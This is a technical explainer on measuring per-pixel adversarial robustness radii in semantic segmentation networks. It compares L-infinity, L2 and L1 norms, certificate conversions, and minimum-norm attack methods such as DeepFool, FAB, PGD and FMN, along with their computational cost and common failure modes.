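The norm's mismatch with human vision matters less for small radii. Carlini and Wagner describe changes to the lowest-order bit as impossible to detect visually, so a better measure of visibility would add little at one grey level or less. The joint perturbations that Rony and colleagues found had average norms of only 1.0 grey level on Cityscapes and 2.2 on Pascal VOC, even for a network trained to resist attacks. Visibility is also not obviously the right criterion for a safety measure, because a visible disturbance can still cause a harmful error.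 The mismatch is a much stronger objection to treating, say, 16 grey levels as a general threshold of visibility.

### The number of inputs

The linear formula divides the margin by a sum over all the inputs that influence the pixel. If more inputs contribute and their weights don't shrink fast enough, the sum grows and the radius falls. Networks usually start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n for a unit with n inputs, so the sum of the n absolute weights is proportional to √n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of networks, including convolutional ones.

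They then tested whether training removes the effect. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by up to 64 without adding information. After training, the summed absolute gradient of the loss (the error measure that training minimises) still grew in proportion to √n, which implies an eightfold increase over this range. If a pixel's margin stayed the same while its summed weights grew eightfold, its linear radius would fall to an eighth.

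This trend is not specific to L-infinity. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that it appears under every Lp norm once the perturbation limits are scaled to allow a similar change per value. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found a related trend without using L-infinity. They shrank the same high-resolution images to sizes between 64 and 400 pixels per side, trained separate classifiers at each size, and measured the mean squared change needed to make them misclassify 90% of the images they had classified correctly. For the most robust classifier at each size, this change fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 as the images grew. The root-mean-square change fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 grey levels on food photographs, and from about 2.2 to 0.45 on AI-generated images, where the task was to name the generator.

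Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately perturbed images, can prevent the decline. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, strengthening this training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it. Accuracy fell very little until the dependence had nearly disappeared.

These experiments used classifiers, but the linear formula suggests a similar risk for a segmentation pixel as its receptive field grows. A smaller radius would then reflect a real increase in sensitivity to small coordinated changes. It would also make networks harder to compare, because a difference in their radii could come from input size or receptive field size as well as from training. Comparing networks on images of the same size removes the effect of input size but not the effect of receptive field size.

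## What changes if the perturbation is measured in L1 or L2?

Replacing L-infinity with L1 or L2, as Cheng and colleagues allow, changes the measured size of each perturbation but not which ones change a pixel's class. A different perturbation may then be the smallest, the radius changes, and a pixel that looked more fragile than its neighbour may look less fragile.

### The radius of a linear margin in each norm

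Suppose again that a perturbation d changes the margin against one rival from m to m + w·d. Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move this margin:

|w·d| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖d‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here p names the norm that measures the perturbation, and q names its dual, the norm that measures the weights. L-infinity and L1 are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. Closing the gap requires w·d = −m, so the perturbation must have a size of at least m/‖w‖_q. If we ignore the limits of the valid range, some perturbation always reaches this bound, so the radius is

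- in L-infinity, m divided by the sum of the absolute weights (the formula derived earlier);
- in L2, m divided by the Euclidean length of w, √(w₁² + … + wₙ²);
- in L1, m divided by the largest absolute weight.

For the earlier example with m = 1.2 and w = (3, −1, 2), the divisors are 6 for L-infinity, about 3.74 for L2 and 3 for L1. Each perturbation below lowers the margin by exactly 1.2, but is the smallest only when measured in its own norm.

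| Perturbation | L-infinity size | L2 size | L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in L-infinity: (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | **0.2** | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Best in L2: (−0.26, 0.09, −0.17) | 0.26 | **0.32** | 0.51 |
| Best in L1: (−0.4, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** |

The shapes differ because each norm measures the size of a perturbation differently. L-infinity counts only the largest change, so once one value has moved by 0.2, moving the others by 0.2 doesn't increase the norm. L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, so the smallest perturbation changes only the value with the largest weight. L2 squares the changes before adding them, so one large change counts for more than several small ones with the same total, and the smallest perturbation moves each value in proportion to its weight.

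Other values of p give intermediate shapes. For p greater than 1, the best perturbation moves each value in proportion to its absolute weight raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 1.5, that power is 2, and the perturbation in the example is (−0.30, 0.03, −0.13), which is more concentrated than the L2 solution but still moves every value. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied p between 1 and 2 in attacks on image classifiers. They found that values from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best trade-off between sparse perturbations, which concentrate on few pixels, and smooth ones, which vary little from one pixel to the next.

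The valid range complicates all three formulas. If the first value in the example can fall by only 0.1, the L-infinity radius rises to 0.3, as shown before. In L2, the first value moves by the full 0.1 and the other two move in proportion to their weights to produce the rest of the required score change, which gives a radius of about 0.41. In L1, the first value again moves by 0.1, and the value with the next largest weight falls by 0.45, so the radius is 0.55.

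This correction is hard to avoid in L1. Suppose the kerb pixel has a margin of 1.4 and its largest weight is 0.05. The simple formula gives an L1 radius of 28 and puts the whole change on one colour value, but no value can move by more than 1. The best valid perturbation pushes at least 28 values to their limits, starting with the most influential. Changes that large also take the image far from the point where the weights were measured, so the linear estimate is probably less reliable in L1 than in L-infinity.

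### Two pixels that change places

Suppose pixels A and B each have a margin of 1. A depends on a single input value with a weight of 10, and B depends on 400 input values with a weight of 0.1 each.

| | L-infinity radius | L2 radius | L1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pixel B | 0.025 | 0.5 | 10 |

The smallest perturbation that flips pixel B is a quarter the size of pixel A's in L-infinity, but five times the size in L2 and a hundred times the size in L1. A change of 0.025, or about six grey levels, is enough to flip pixel B if it is applied to all 400 inputs with the right signs. Changing only one of those inputs, even as far as the valid range allows, lowers pixel B's margin by at most 0.1.

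The reversal depends on how many inputs share the influence. Squaring the ratio of the weights' L1 norm to their L2 norm gives an effective number of inputs, which is 1 for pixel A, 400 for pixel B, and about 2.6 for the three-value example. For a linear margin, the L2 radius equals the L-infinity radius times the square root of this number. Two pixels with the same effective number therefore keep their order when the norm changes from L-infinity to L2, but pixels with very different effective numbers may not. A real image probably contains pixels with very different effective numbers, since some predictions depend on a small patch and others on a large area of the scene.

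### What a radius in one norm implies about the others

For networks that are not linear, the three radii still constrain each other. The largest entry of an array can't exceed its Euclidean length, and its Euclidean length can't exceed the sum of its absolute entries. Applying this to the smallest class-changing perturbation in L2, and then to the smallest in L1, gives

L-infinity radius ≤ L2 radius ≤ L1 radius.

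In the other direction, an array of n values, each at most ε in size, has Euclidean length at most √n × ε, so the L2 radius is at most √n times the L-infinity radius. By a similar argument, the L1 radius is at most √n times the L2 radius. Pixels A and B are the two extreme cases, since pixel A's radii are all equal and pixel B's grow by a factor of √400 = 20 from L-infinity to L2 and again from L2 to L1.

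Qu and colleagues use their L2 ranking of pixels to guide attacks in all three norms because, they say, a pixel with a larger L2 certified radius also has larger L1 and L-infinity certified radii. Pixel B is a counterexample, because its L2 radius is larger than pixel A's but its L-infinity radius is smaller. They support the claim by noting that an array's L-infinity norm is at most its L2 norm and its L1 norm is at most √n times its L2 norm. With these facts, a pixel's L2 radius gives upper limits on its L-infinity and L1 radii, but a pixel with a higher limit can still have a smaller radius.

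The inequalities do support a much weaker rule. If one pixel's L2 radius is more than √n times another's, its L-infinity and L1 radii are also larger. With 400 inputs, √n is 20, but the L2 radii of pixels A and B differ by a factor of only 5. For a colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, √n is about 1,774, and few pairs of pixels are likely to differ by that much.

The L2 ranking may still be useful as a rule of thumb. It strengthened Qu and colleagues' attack in every norm they tried. The relative gain in reducing pixel accuracy averaged 13.9% across all settings and was 12.7% in one L-infinity test on the network PSPNet. This suggests that the L2 order carries some information about the other norms, although the experiment measured the attack's success, not the order of the pixels.

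### Converting a guarantee

Once someone has found a perturbation, anyone with the array can compute its size in all three norms, and each size is an upper bound on the radius in that norm. Without the array, the inequalities between the norms still give a limit. For example, the joint perturbation of 0.53 grey levels that Rony and colleagues found for a full-size street image has an L2 norm of at most about 5.2.

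A certificate is harder to convert, since it must cover every perturbation of the new kind.

| Certificate of size r in | Implied in L-infinity | Implied in L2 | Implied in L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | r | r | r |
| L2 | r/√n | r | r |
| L1 | r/n | r/√n | r |

On Cityscapes images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, Massena and colleagues guarantee an average pixel accuracy of at least 77.3% under any perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 0.17. Such an image has 3,145,728 colour values, and the square root of that is about 1,774. The L2 guarantee therefore implies an L-infinity guarantee of only 0.17/1,774, or about 0.000096 (0.024 grey levels).

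The original guarantee covers substantial changes to a few colour values, but only tiny changes to each value if the whole image is disturbed. An L2 norm of 0.17 allows one value to move by 43 grey levels, 100 values to move by 4.3 each, or 10,000 values to move by 0.43 each. If all values move equally, each can move by only 0.024 grey levels.

The converted figure can understate a single pixel's L-infinity radius for two reasons. First, only the values in the pixel's receptive field can influence its class, so n can be the number of those values instead of the number in the whole image. For a receptive field 404 pixels across, √n is about 700, and an L2 certificate of 0.17 implies about 0.062 grey levels. Second, dividing by √n allows for the worst case, in which all inputs matter equally, as they do for pixel B. If a few inputs dominate, the true L-infinity radius is much larger than the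 converted figure, but we can't tell this from an L2 certificate alone.

### Which disturbances each norm suits

The table gives the sizes of four disturbances to a full-size Cityscapes image, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Disturbance | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| A 50 × 50 sticker turns black to white | 1 | 87 | 7,500 |
| Every value rises by one grey level | 0.0039 | 9.8 | 24,672 |
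| Random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level | about 0.02 | 9.8 | about 19,700 |

L-infinity suits small changes across the whole image, such as rounding or a slight shift in brightness. Under L-infinity, a single faulty pixel can be as large a perturbation as a sticker that covers 2,500 pixels. L1 suits a few strong changes, such as those from faulty elements in a camera sensor. A faulty pixel has an L1 size of only 3, but a barely perceptible change in brightness across the image is more than three times as large in L1 as the sticker.

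L2 measures the total energy of a disturbance, which makes it the natural norm for random noise. If independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input, the standard deviation of a linear margin is σ times the Euclidean length of w. The chance that the noise changes the pixel's class then depends only on the ratio of the L2 radius to σ. With σ = 0.1, pixel A has a ratio of 1 and changes class about 16% of the time. Pixel B has a ratio of 5 and changes class about three times in ten million, although a coordinated change of only 0.025 per input would be enough to change it. L2 is therefore the better norm for ranking these pixels by robustness to sensor noise, while L-infinity is better for a deliberate, faint, image-wide attack.

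Using a large L1 limit to certify pixels against stickers doesn't work. A limit of 7,500 would include the 50 × 50 sticker, but also a change of 0.30 grey levels to every value in the image. Rony and colleagues needed only 0.26 grey levels on average to make one convolutional network misclassify nearly every labelled pixel. For that network, an L1 certificate large enough to include the sticker would therefore be false for most pixels of a typical image.

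The same example shows that an L1 limit restricts the total change but not how it is distributed. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much successful L1 attacks depend on large changes to single values. They kept the L1 limit fixed and capped the change to any one colour value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and normally trained image classifier, caps of 32 grey levels or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' original success. The median largest change fell by 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled.

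In one ImageNet test, the L1 limit was 20 and the change to each value was capped at 4 grey levels, so using the whole limit required changes to at least 1,275 values. The attack still succeeded on 85% of the images, compared with 89% without the cap. Based on the linear formula, this may be because spreading the change over many inputs adds little to the L1 total if their weights are close to the largest one. A cap's protection varied more among classifiers trained to resist attacks, and no single cap suited every attack and model. The best L1 perturbation is therefore concentrated when a few inputs have clearly larger weights than the rest, but a network can be nearly as vulnerable to changes that are much more spread out.

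### What changes in the search and in the proof

In a search with a fixed size limit, the norm determines both how to take each step and how to bring the perturbation back within the limit. In L-infinity, each step changes every value by the same amount, and the clipping described earlier enforces the limit. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes the L2 version for an attack on a single network output. The attack divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, steps in that direction, and scales down the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the limit.

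In L1, the step that returns the perturbation to within the limit is a soft threshold. It subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. The amount is chosen so that the sizes of the remaining changes add up to the limit. For example, if the perturbation is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the limit is 0.4, the amount is 0.15 and the result is (0.35, −0.05, 0).

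| Norm | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Clip each value at 0.4 | (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) |
| L2 | Shrink all values by the same factor | (0.37, −0.15, 0.07) |
| L1 | Subtract 0.15 from each size, but stop at zero | (0.35, −0.05, 0) |

The L1 operation removes small changes, which is one reason L1 searches tend to produce sparse perturbations. It must also account for the valid range at every step. Shirian and colleagues combine the L1 limit, the valid range and their cap in one exact operation inside the search. When they applied the cap only to finished perturbations, the success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower, because the search could no longer move the lost change elsewhere.

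Searching for the smallest perturbation, rather than any perturbation within a fixed limit, is simplest in L2 because the squared L2 norm is smooth, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it. The L-infinity and L1 norms have corners where the gradient is undefined. For L-infinity, Rony and colleagues follow each gradient step with a separate calculation that picks the best cap on all the changes. Soft thresholding can replace that calculation in L1.

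Proof methods also depend on the norm. The L2 certificate of Massena and colleagues was the margin divided by √2 × L, where L is an upper limit on how fast the scores can change. In L1 the factor √2 becomes 1, and in L-infinity it becomes 2. The factor comes from the smallest change that makes two scores equal. If they are 1.4 apart, each can move by 0.7, and these changes together have an L1 norm of 1.4, an L2 norm of 0.99 and an L-infinity norm of 0.7.

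Converting an L2 certificate to L-infinity takes more than changing the factor, because L must also be a limit in L-infinity. Their networks keep L at 1 in L2, but their L-infinity rate can still be as high as √n, which brings back the large loss from the conversion example. Many guarantees for large segmentation networks are in L2, including those from smoothing with Gaussian noise, so getting an L-infinity radius means accepting this loss or using a different proof method.

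### Comparisons on the same segmentation network

Qu and colleagues attacked three networks, each on a different dataset, in all three norms. One dataset was ADE20K, which covers 150 object categories. They limited the perturbation to 750 in L1, 1.5 in L2 and 0.006 (about 1.5 grey levels) in L-infinity. The table shows the pixel accuracy after a standard multi-step attack.

| Network and dataset | No attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
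|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Pascal VOC | 94.4% | 37.7% | 39.7% | 30.5% |
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 95.2% | 63.0% | 58.1% | 26.1% |
| PSANet, ADE20K | 79.4% | 17.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |

The Cityscapes network kept far more of its accuracy than the Pascal VOC network in L1 and L2, but slightly less in L-infinity. Image size may explain part of this. The Cityscapes images had 1,024 × 512 pixels, so the L-infinity limit permitted perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 7.5, five times the L2 limit. On the smaller Pascal VOC photographs, the same L-infinity limit permitted less total change. The networks and datasets also differ, so the norm alone can't explain the reversal.

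The L1 column may overstate the networks' robustness. In Qu and colleagues' formula, the L1 attack changes values in proportion to the gradient, which is the best direction for L2. An attack that concentrated on the most influential values might have lowered accuracy further.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench (2025)* makes a much larger comparison, reporting the lowest mean intersection over union across three attacks for each of 76 segmentation models. With an L-infinity limit of 8 grey levels, almost all the models failed completely. They did slightly better against L2 attacks, which models with higher accuracy on ordinary images also tended to resist better. Large versions of two models, SegFormer and InternImage, resisted L2 attacks somewhat but hardly resisted L-infinity attacks.

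The benchmark also tested the models on blur, noise, fog and other common image corruptions. Models that resisted these better also tended to resist L2 attacks better, though the correlation was not strong. There was no such correlation for L-infinity attacks. This pattern fits the link between L2 and random noise, but the L-infinity result is weak evidence against a connection because nearly every model scored close to zero, leaving little variation to correlate. A smaller L-infinity limit would have been more informative.

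*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) introduced one of the three attacks in the benchmark. In its tests, the attack was stronger than two competing attacks under both L-infinity and L2 limits, although changing the norm can change which pixel is most fragile.

All these comparisons depend on the limits chosen for each norm, because no L2 size naturally corresponds to 8 grey levels in L-infinity. Duhme and colleagues address this for classifiers by setting a separate limit for each norm, model and dataset, aiming each time to cut accuracy to a third of its unperturbed value. They can then compare the shapes of equally damaging perturbations.

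Single-pixel radii don't need such a limit. One could estimate every pixel's radius in L-infinity and in L2, rank the pixels by each, and count the pairs that are ordered differently in the two rankings. None of these segmentation studies reports that count, so it is unclear how often pixels in real images switch order as A and B do.

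## How can a small class-changing perturbation be found for one pixel?

Researchers search for a perturbation that changes the pixel's class and then try to make it smaller, because no formula gives a pixel's robustness radius in a real network. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that finding the smallest perturbation is NP-hard for all but trivial classifiers, so no known method solves every case quickly.

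If running the network on the perturbed image shows that the pixel's class has changed, the perturbation's norm is an upper bound on the radius, however crude the search was. A search can miss class-changing perturbations, so its failure doesn't show that none exists. When Rony and colleagues tested attacks on whole Cityscapes images, a standard attack on one convolutional network failed on at least half of the images, even when it could change every colour value by up to 255 grey levels. Their own attack succeeded on the same network with a median norm of 0.24 grey levels.

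A search gives only an upper bound on a pixel's radius, so if searches find norms of 0.5 grey levels for one pixel and 1.0 for another, the second may still have the smaller radius. Scionis and colleagues propose rejecting a new classifier early if a quick search finds smaller perturbations for it than a long search found for an established one. Further searching can only lower the new classifier's estimates. But the established classifier may also be weaker than its estimates suggest, so the shortcut is reliable only if the long search came close to the true radii.

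### One condition on one margin

Let c be the class that the network predicts at the chosen pixel of the unperturbed image. Let M(δ) be the score of c minus the highest score of any other class at that pixel when the input is x + δ. The problem is then to

minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to M(δ) < 0 and x + δ being a valid image.

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) and *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) state the problem this way for whole-image classifiers, with the true label in place of c. To apply their methods to a segmentation network, we use only the scores at one position of the output.

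The margin is more useful to a search than the class because it shows whether a change to the image has brought the pixel closer to a new class, even when the class stays the same. The gradient of the margin lists how fast the margin changes as each input value increases. One backward pass through the network computes all 6.3 million of these rates for a full-size Cityscapes image. The methods below all use this gradient, so they require access to the network's weights.

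### The first-order estimate

If the margin were linear, the radius would be the margin divided by the sum of its absolute weights. For a real network, we can put the gradient at the unperturbed image in place of the weights:

r ≈ M(0) / (sum of the absolute values of the gradient of M).

The estimate is the smallest ratio across the rival classes, and computing it takes one gradient per rival class. It can be larger or smaller than the true minimum perturbation because the gradient may change on the way to the class boundary.

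For example, suppose that a pixel depends on only two input values, and that changing them by a and b grey levels gives the margin

M = 2 + 1.5a − 0.5b − ab.

At the unperturbed image, the margin is 2 and the gradient is (1.5, −0.5), so the estimate is 2/(1.5 + 0.5) = 1 grey level. This estimate corresponds to lowering the first value and raising the second by 1, but at (−1, 1) the margin is still 1 because the last term adds 1. Lowering both values by ε instead gives a margin of 2 − ε − ε², which reaches zero at ε = 1. No smaller perturbation brings the margin to zero, so the radius is 1 grey level. The estimate happens to match the radius here, even though the perturbation derived from the gradient doesn't change the class.

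### Repeated linearisation

DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, corrects the estimate by recomputing it after each step. It moves the image to the nearest boundary predicted by the gradients, recomputes the gradients there, and moves again until the class changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% because the last step often stops exactly on the boundary.

In the example, the first step leads to (−1, 1), where the margin is 1 and the gradient is (0.5, 0.5). The second step therefore lowers both values by 1 and reaches (−2, 0), where the margin is −1. This changes the class, but the perturbation's norm is 2, twice the radius. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. At each step, the method looks for the shortest way from the current image to the boundary and ignores the distance from the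 original.

Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, biases each step towards the original image. At (−1, 1), the gradient predicts a boundary along the line a + b = −2. DeepFool moves to the nearest point on this line to the current image, (−2, 0). The nearest point to the original image is (−1, −1), which is the best perturbation in this example. FAB takes a weighted average of the two points instead of moving straight to the second, because the predicted line is reliable only near the current image. In their tests on small images, Croce and Hein limited the second point's weight to 10%. At that limit, the average here is (−1.9, −0.1).

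This point changes the class, so FAB records it, moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues. If we ignore the slight overshoot that FAB normally adds to each step, the next two class-changing points have norms of about 1.4 and 1.3. At the end, FAB makes three more attempts to shrink the best perturbation along the straight line to the original image.

Croce and Hein compared these attacks on small-image classifiers by measuring the accuracy that remained under attack, averaged over 30 combinations of dataset, classifier and size limit. DeepFool left 58.8% accuracy, FAB with 100 random restarts left 45.5%, and projected gradient descent, a fixed-size attack described below, left 46.1%. On larger ImageNet images, projected gradient descent did slightly better than FAB, leaving 26.9% accuracy against 27.8%.

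Rony and colleagues left DeepFool and FAB out of their whole-image experiments. Both methods project an image onto a predicted class boundary, and for a whole image the projection would have to satisfy nearly all of the two million conditions at once, each with its own gradient. Both methods work for a single pixel just as they do for a classifier, because the pixel has only one boundary for each of the 18 rival classes and crossing any of them is enough. Projecting onto one boundary while keeping the input values within the valid range takes about as long as sorting those values.

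### A fixed size, and bisection on the size

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a class-changing perturbation of L-infinity size at most ε. It starts at the original image or at a random point in the box of radius ε around it. Each step moves every input value by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the margin, then clips the result to the box and the valid input range. The search stops when the pixel's class changes or the steps run out.

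PGD doesn't minimize the size of the perturbation, so we have to run it at several sizes, which we can choose by bisection. We start with an interval from zero to a size at which the attack succeeded, and run the attack at the midpoint. The midpoint becomes the new upper end if the attack succeeds and the new lower end if it fails, and we repeat with the smaller interval.

The kerb pixel from earlier had a linear radius of 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1. The table shows 13 halvings of the unit interval, assuming that PGD succeeds at every size above that radius.

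| Halving | Size tried | Class changed? | New bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | yes | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | yes | 0 to 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | yes | 0 to 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | yes | 0 to 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.01563 | yes | 0 to 0.01563 |
| 7 | 0.00781 | yes | 0 to 0.00781 |
| 8 | 0.00391 | no | 0.00391 to 0.00781 |
| 9 | 0.00586 | yes | 0.00391 to 0.00586 |
| 10 | 0.00488 | yes | 0.00391 to 0.00488 |
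| 11 | 0.00439 | yes | 0.00391 to 0.00439 |
| 12 | 0.00415 | yes | 0.00391 to 0.00415 |
| 13 | 0.00403 | yes | 0.00391 to 0.00403 |

The last bracket is 1/2¹³ wide, or about 0.0001, which is 0.03 grey levels. Rony and colleagues used the same 13 halvings in their whole-image tests. This is precise enough for a radius near one grey level, but an error of 0.03 is about 12% of a radius of 0.26 grey levels, so a few more halvings would be worthwhile there.

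A first-order estimate lets us skip most of the early halvings in the binary search. If the estimate is 0.004 and PGD succeeds at twice that, six halvings narrow the bracket from 0.008 to 0.000125.

Only the upper end of the bracket is a proven bound. If PGD misses an existing perturbation at the seventh halving, the search never tries a smaller size. Even if every later attempt succeeds, it reports about 0.0079, nearly twice the true radius. Using a stronger attack in the bisection reduces this risk. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) introduces one candidate. In its comparison, with 1,000 steps per attack, this attack raised classifiers' error rates by 3.5 percentage points more than PGD and 1.6 points more than the next-best attack.

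### Searching for the smallest size directly

Some attacks adjust the size during a single run. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) by Pintor and colleagues alternates between changing the size of the box and changing the perturbation inside it:

- If the search hasn't yet found a class-changing perturbation, FMN sets the box to the current norm plus the first-order estimate of the remaining distance.
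- If the current perturbation changes the class, FMN saves it if it is the smallest so far and shrinks the box by a small percentage.
- If the current perturbation doesn't change the class but an earlier one did, FMN enlarges the box by a small percentage.
- After each adjustment, FMN takes a gradient step to lower the margin and clips the result to the new box and the valid range.

With a rate of 5%, a success at 2 grey levels shrinks the box to 1.9, and a failure at 1.9 then enlarges it to 1.995. The rate falls during the run, so the perturbation settles close to the class boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024) chooses the attack's settings automatically and starts with no size limit, so that the first steps can try perturbations of any size.

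Matyasko and Chau's attack, PDPGD, minimises the perturbation's norm plus a weighted penalty for not having changed the class. If the weight is too small, the class stays the same, and if it is too large, the perturbation grows larger than necessary. Older attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, run a full search for each weight they try, whereas PDPGD updates the weight and the perturbation together.

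After each gradient step, the method reduces the L-infinity norm with a separate operation that shrinks the largest changes to a common cap and leaves the rest alone. The operation's strength sets the total amount it removes, so a strength of 0.2 turns (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) into (0.3, −0.2, 0.1).

### How the methods compare now

Scionis and colleagues made the most recent large comparison in July 2026, using 30 image classifiers, nearly all trained to resist attacks. They added a new method, APGDmin, which takes PGD-style steps but adapts the box during the run, as FMN does. They then used a program to divide a budget of queries among the attacks. A query is one forward or backward pass, so a 500-step run uses 1,000.

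For L-infinity, with 12,000 queries per image, the program gave 7,500 to APGDmin, 3,500 to PDPGD and 1,000 to FMN. Runs from random starting points used 8,700 of these queries. With 4,000 queries, it gave 3,200 to APGDmin, 800 to FMN and none to PDPGD. Tripling the budget raised the average score on classifiers not used to choose the budget only from 99.3 to 99.6, on a scale where 100 means matching the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image. The scale doesn't account for smaller perturbations that every attack in the pool missed.

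Fixed-size attacks are still competitive. At its standard L-infinity sizes, AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, lowered accuracy by 0.2 points more on average than the new combination did. Finding a radius with AutoAttack requires a separate run at each size.

An attack's results can depend as much on its implementation as on the method. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks with equal query budgets. It found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack gave clearly different results.

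None of these classifiers is a segmentation network, so the ranking may not hold for single pixels. FMN or APGDmin with a few restarts seems a reasonable default, because both adjust the perturbation size automatically, without a separate run for each size.

### The cost for a whole image

A 500-step search for each of the 2,097,152 pixels in a full-size Cityscapes image takes about a billion gradient computations. Rony and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one A100 GPU to run 500 steps on each of the 500 validation images with their largest model, or roughly 0.35 seconds per step. A gradient for one pixel probably takes about as long, because the network still has to process the image.

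| Task for one image | Gradient computations | Time at this speed |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate against the runner-up, every pixel | 2,097,152 | 8.4 days |
| 500-step search, every pixel | 1,048,576,000 | 11.5 years |
| 500-step search, 1,000 pixels | 500,000 | 2 days |

Trying several rival classes or restarts multiplies these figures. Cropping the image to the pixel's receptive field can reduce them for some convolutional networks. For example, a 404 × 404 pixel field covers about a thirteenth of the full image. Cropping doesn't help with a transformer that exchanges information across the whole input.

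Memory can also be a limit. Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB to compute gradients for one full-size image with one of their convolutional networks.

### Sampling pixels and reusing perturbations

A complete map takes so much computation that most studies would have to sample pixels. It is better to group pixels by predicted class and by distance to the nearest pixel of another class, then draw some from each group, because a purely random sample of a street scene would contain many road and building pixels and few from riders or traffic lights. With 19 classes, five distance bands and ten pixels per group, this gives at most 950 pixels.

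Distance from an edge matters. Song and colleagues report that attacks optimised on foreground pixels, which lie near class boundaries, are stronger than attacks optimised on the whole scene. Grouping pixels by object size is also useful. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) found that small objects are often easier to attack, even in networks that protect large ones.

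An average for the whole image must weight each group by its share of the pixels. Suppose pixels near edges make up 10% of an image and have an average radius of 0.5 grey levels, while the others average 2. The image average is 1.85, but the unweighted average of equal-sized samples from the two groups would be about 1.25.

Random sampling is a poor way to find the weakest pixels. If only 100 pixels in a full-size image have radii below some limit, a sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of including any of them. First-order estimates can suggest which pixels to check instead.

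A search for one pixel can also give upper bounds for others with almost no extra computation, because the network outputs a class for every pixel each time it processes a perturbed image. If a perturbation of 0.8 grey levels meant for one pixel also changes the class of 300 others, then 0.8 is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation for each of them. A program can keep the smallest such norm for each pixel during a run. A joint perturbation can supply a first bound for nearly every pixel in the same way.

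These perturbations also make good starting points. FMN can take an image that already has a different class, run a ten-step bisection between it and the original, and start from the result. Neighbouring pixels share much of their receptive fields, so a perturbation for one is likely to be useful for the next, although the search may then stay near a solution that is poor for both.

### How searches fail, and how to notice

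A gradient can vanish even when the class is easy to change. Many attacks replace the margin with the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the softmax probabilities. If we multiply all the kerb pixel's scores by 100, its class and radius stay the same, but its margin becomes 140 and the probability of sidewalk falls to about 10⁻⁶¹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this probability to zero, so the loss gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move.

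Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence for small images. With perturbations of up to 8 grey levels, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 90.2%. Dividing the scores by a million before the attack lowered accuracy to 12.9%, and also using larger steps lowered it to 2.5%. FAB lowered it to 0.3% without any adjustment, because rescaling the scores changes the margin and its gradient by the same factor.

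Song and colleagues observed that attacking pixels with a confidence of 1 has minimal effect. Such pixels may be stable, but a vanishing gradient would produce the same result. Using the margin between logits would help to tell the two apart. In networks that build their scores from masks and class probabilities, even the margin can have a vanishing gradient, so the search may need to use values from before the conversion to probabilities. If a gradient-free method finds smaller perturbations than a gradient-based one, the gradients are probably misleading. Scionis and colleagues warn that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks.

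Too few steps, or steps that are too small, also inflate the estimate. Ten steps of 0.01 grey levels can't reach the edge of a box of one grey level. The simplest check is to double the number of steps, and then the number of restarts, until the smallest norm stops falling. Another check is to compare boxes of different sizes. Larger boxes contain smaller ones, so an attack that succeeds at 2 grey levels but fails at 3 has missed a perturbation that exists.

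Searching only against the runner-up can miss a closer class, as it would have done for the kerb pixel. On Cityscapes, it is practical to estimate the distance to all 18 other classes to first order for a sampled pixel, then run full searches on the closest few. Scionis and colleagues ran separate searches targeting each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

Some errors occur after the search has succeeded. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return the last perturbation instead of the smallest successful one. Rounding to 8 bits may also undo the class change. It is therefore worth running the network once more on the exact array to be reported and measuring the perturbation's norm on the original colour scale. A study that makes claims about image files should make these checks after saving and reloading the image.

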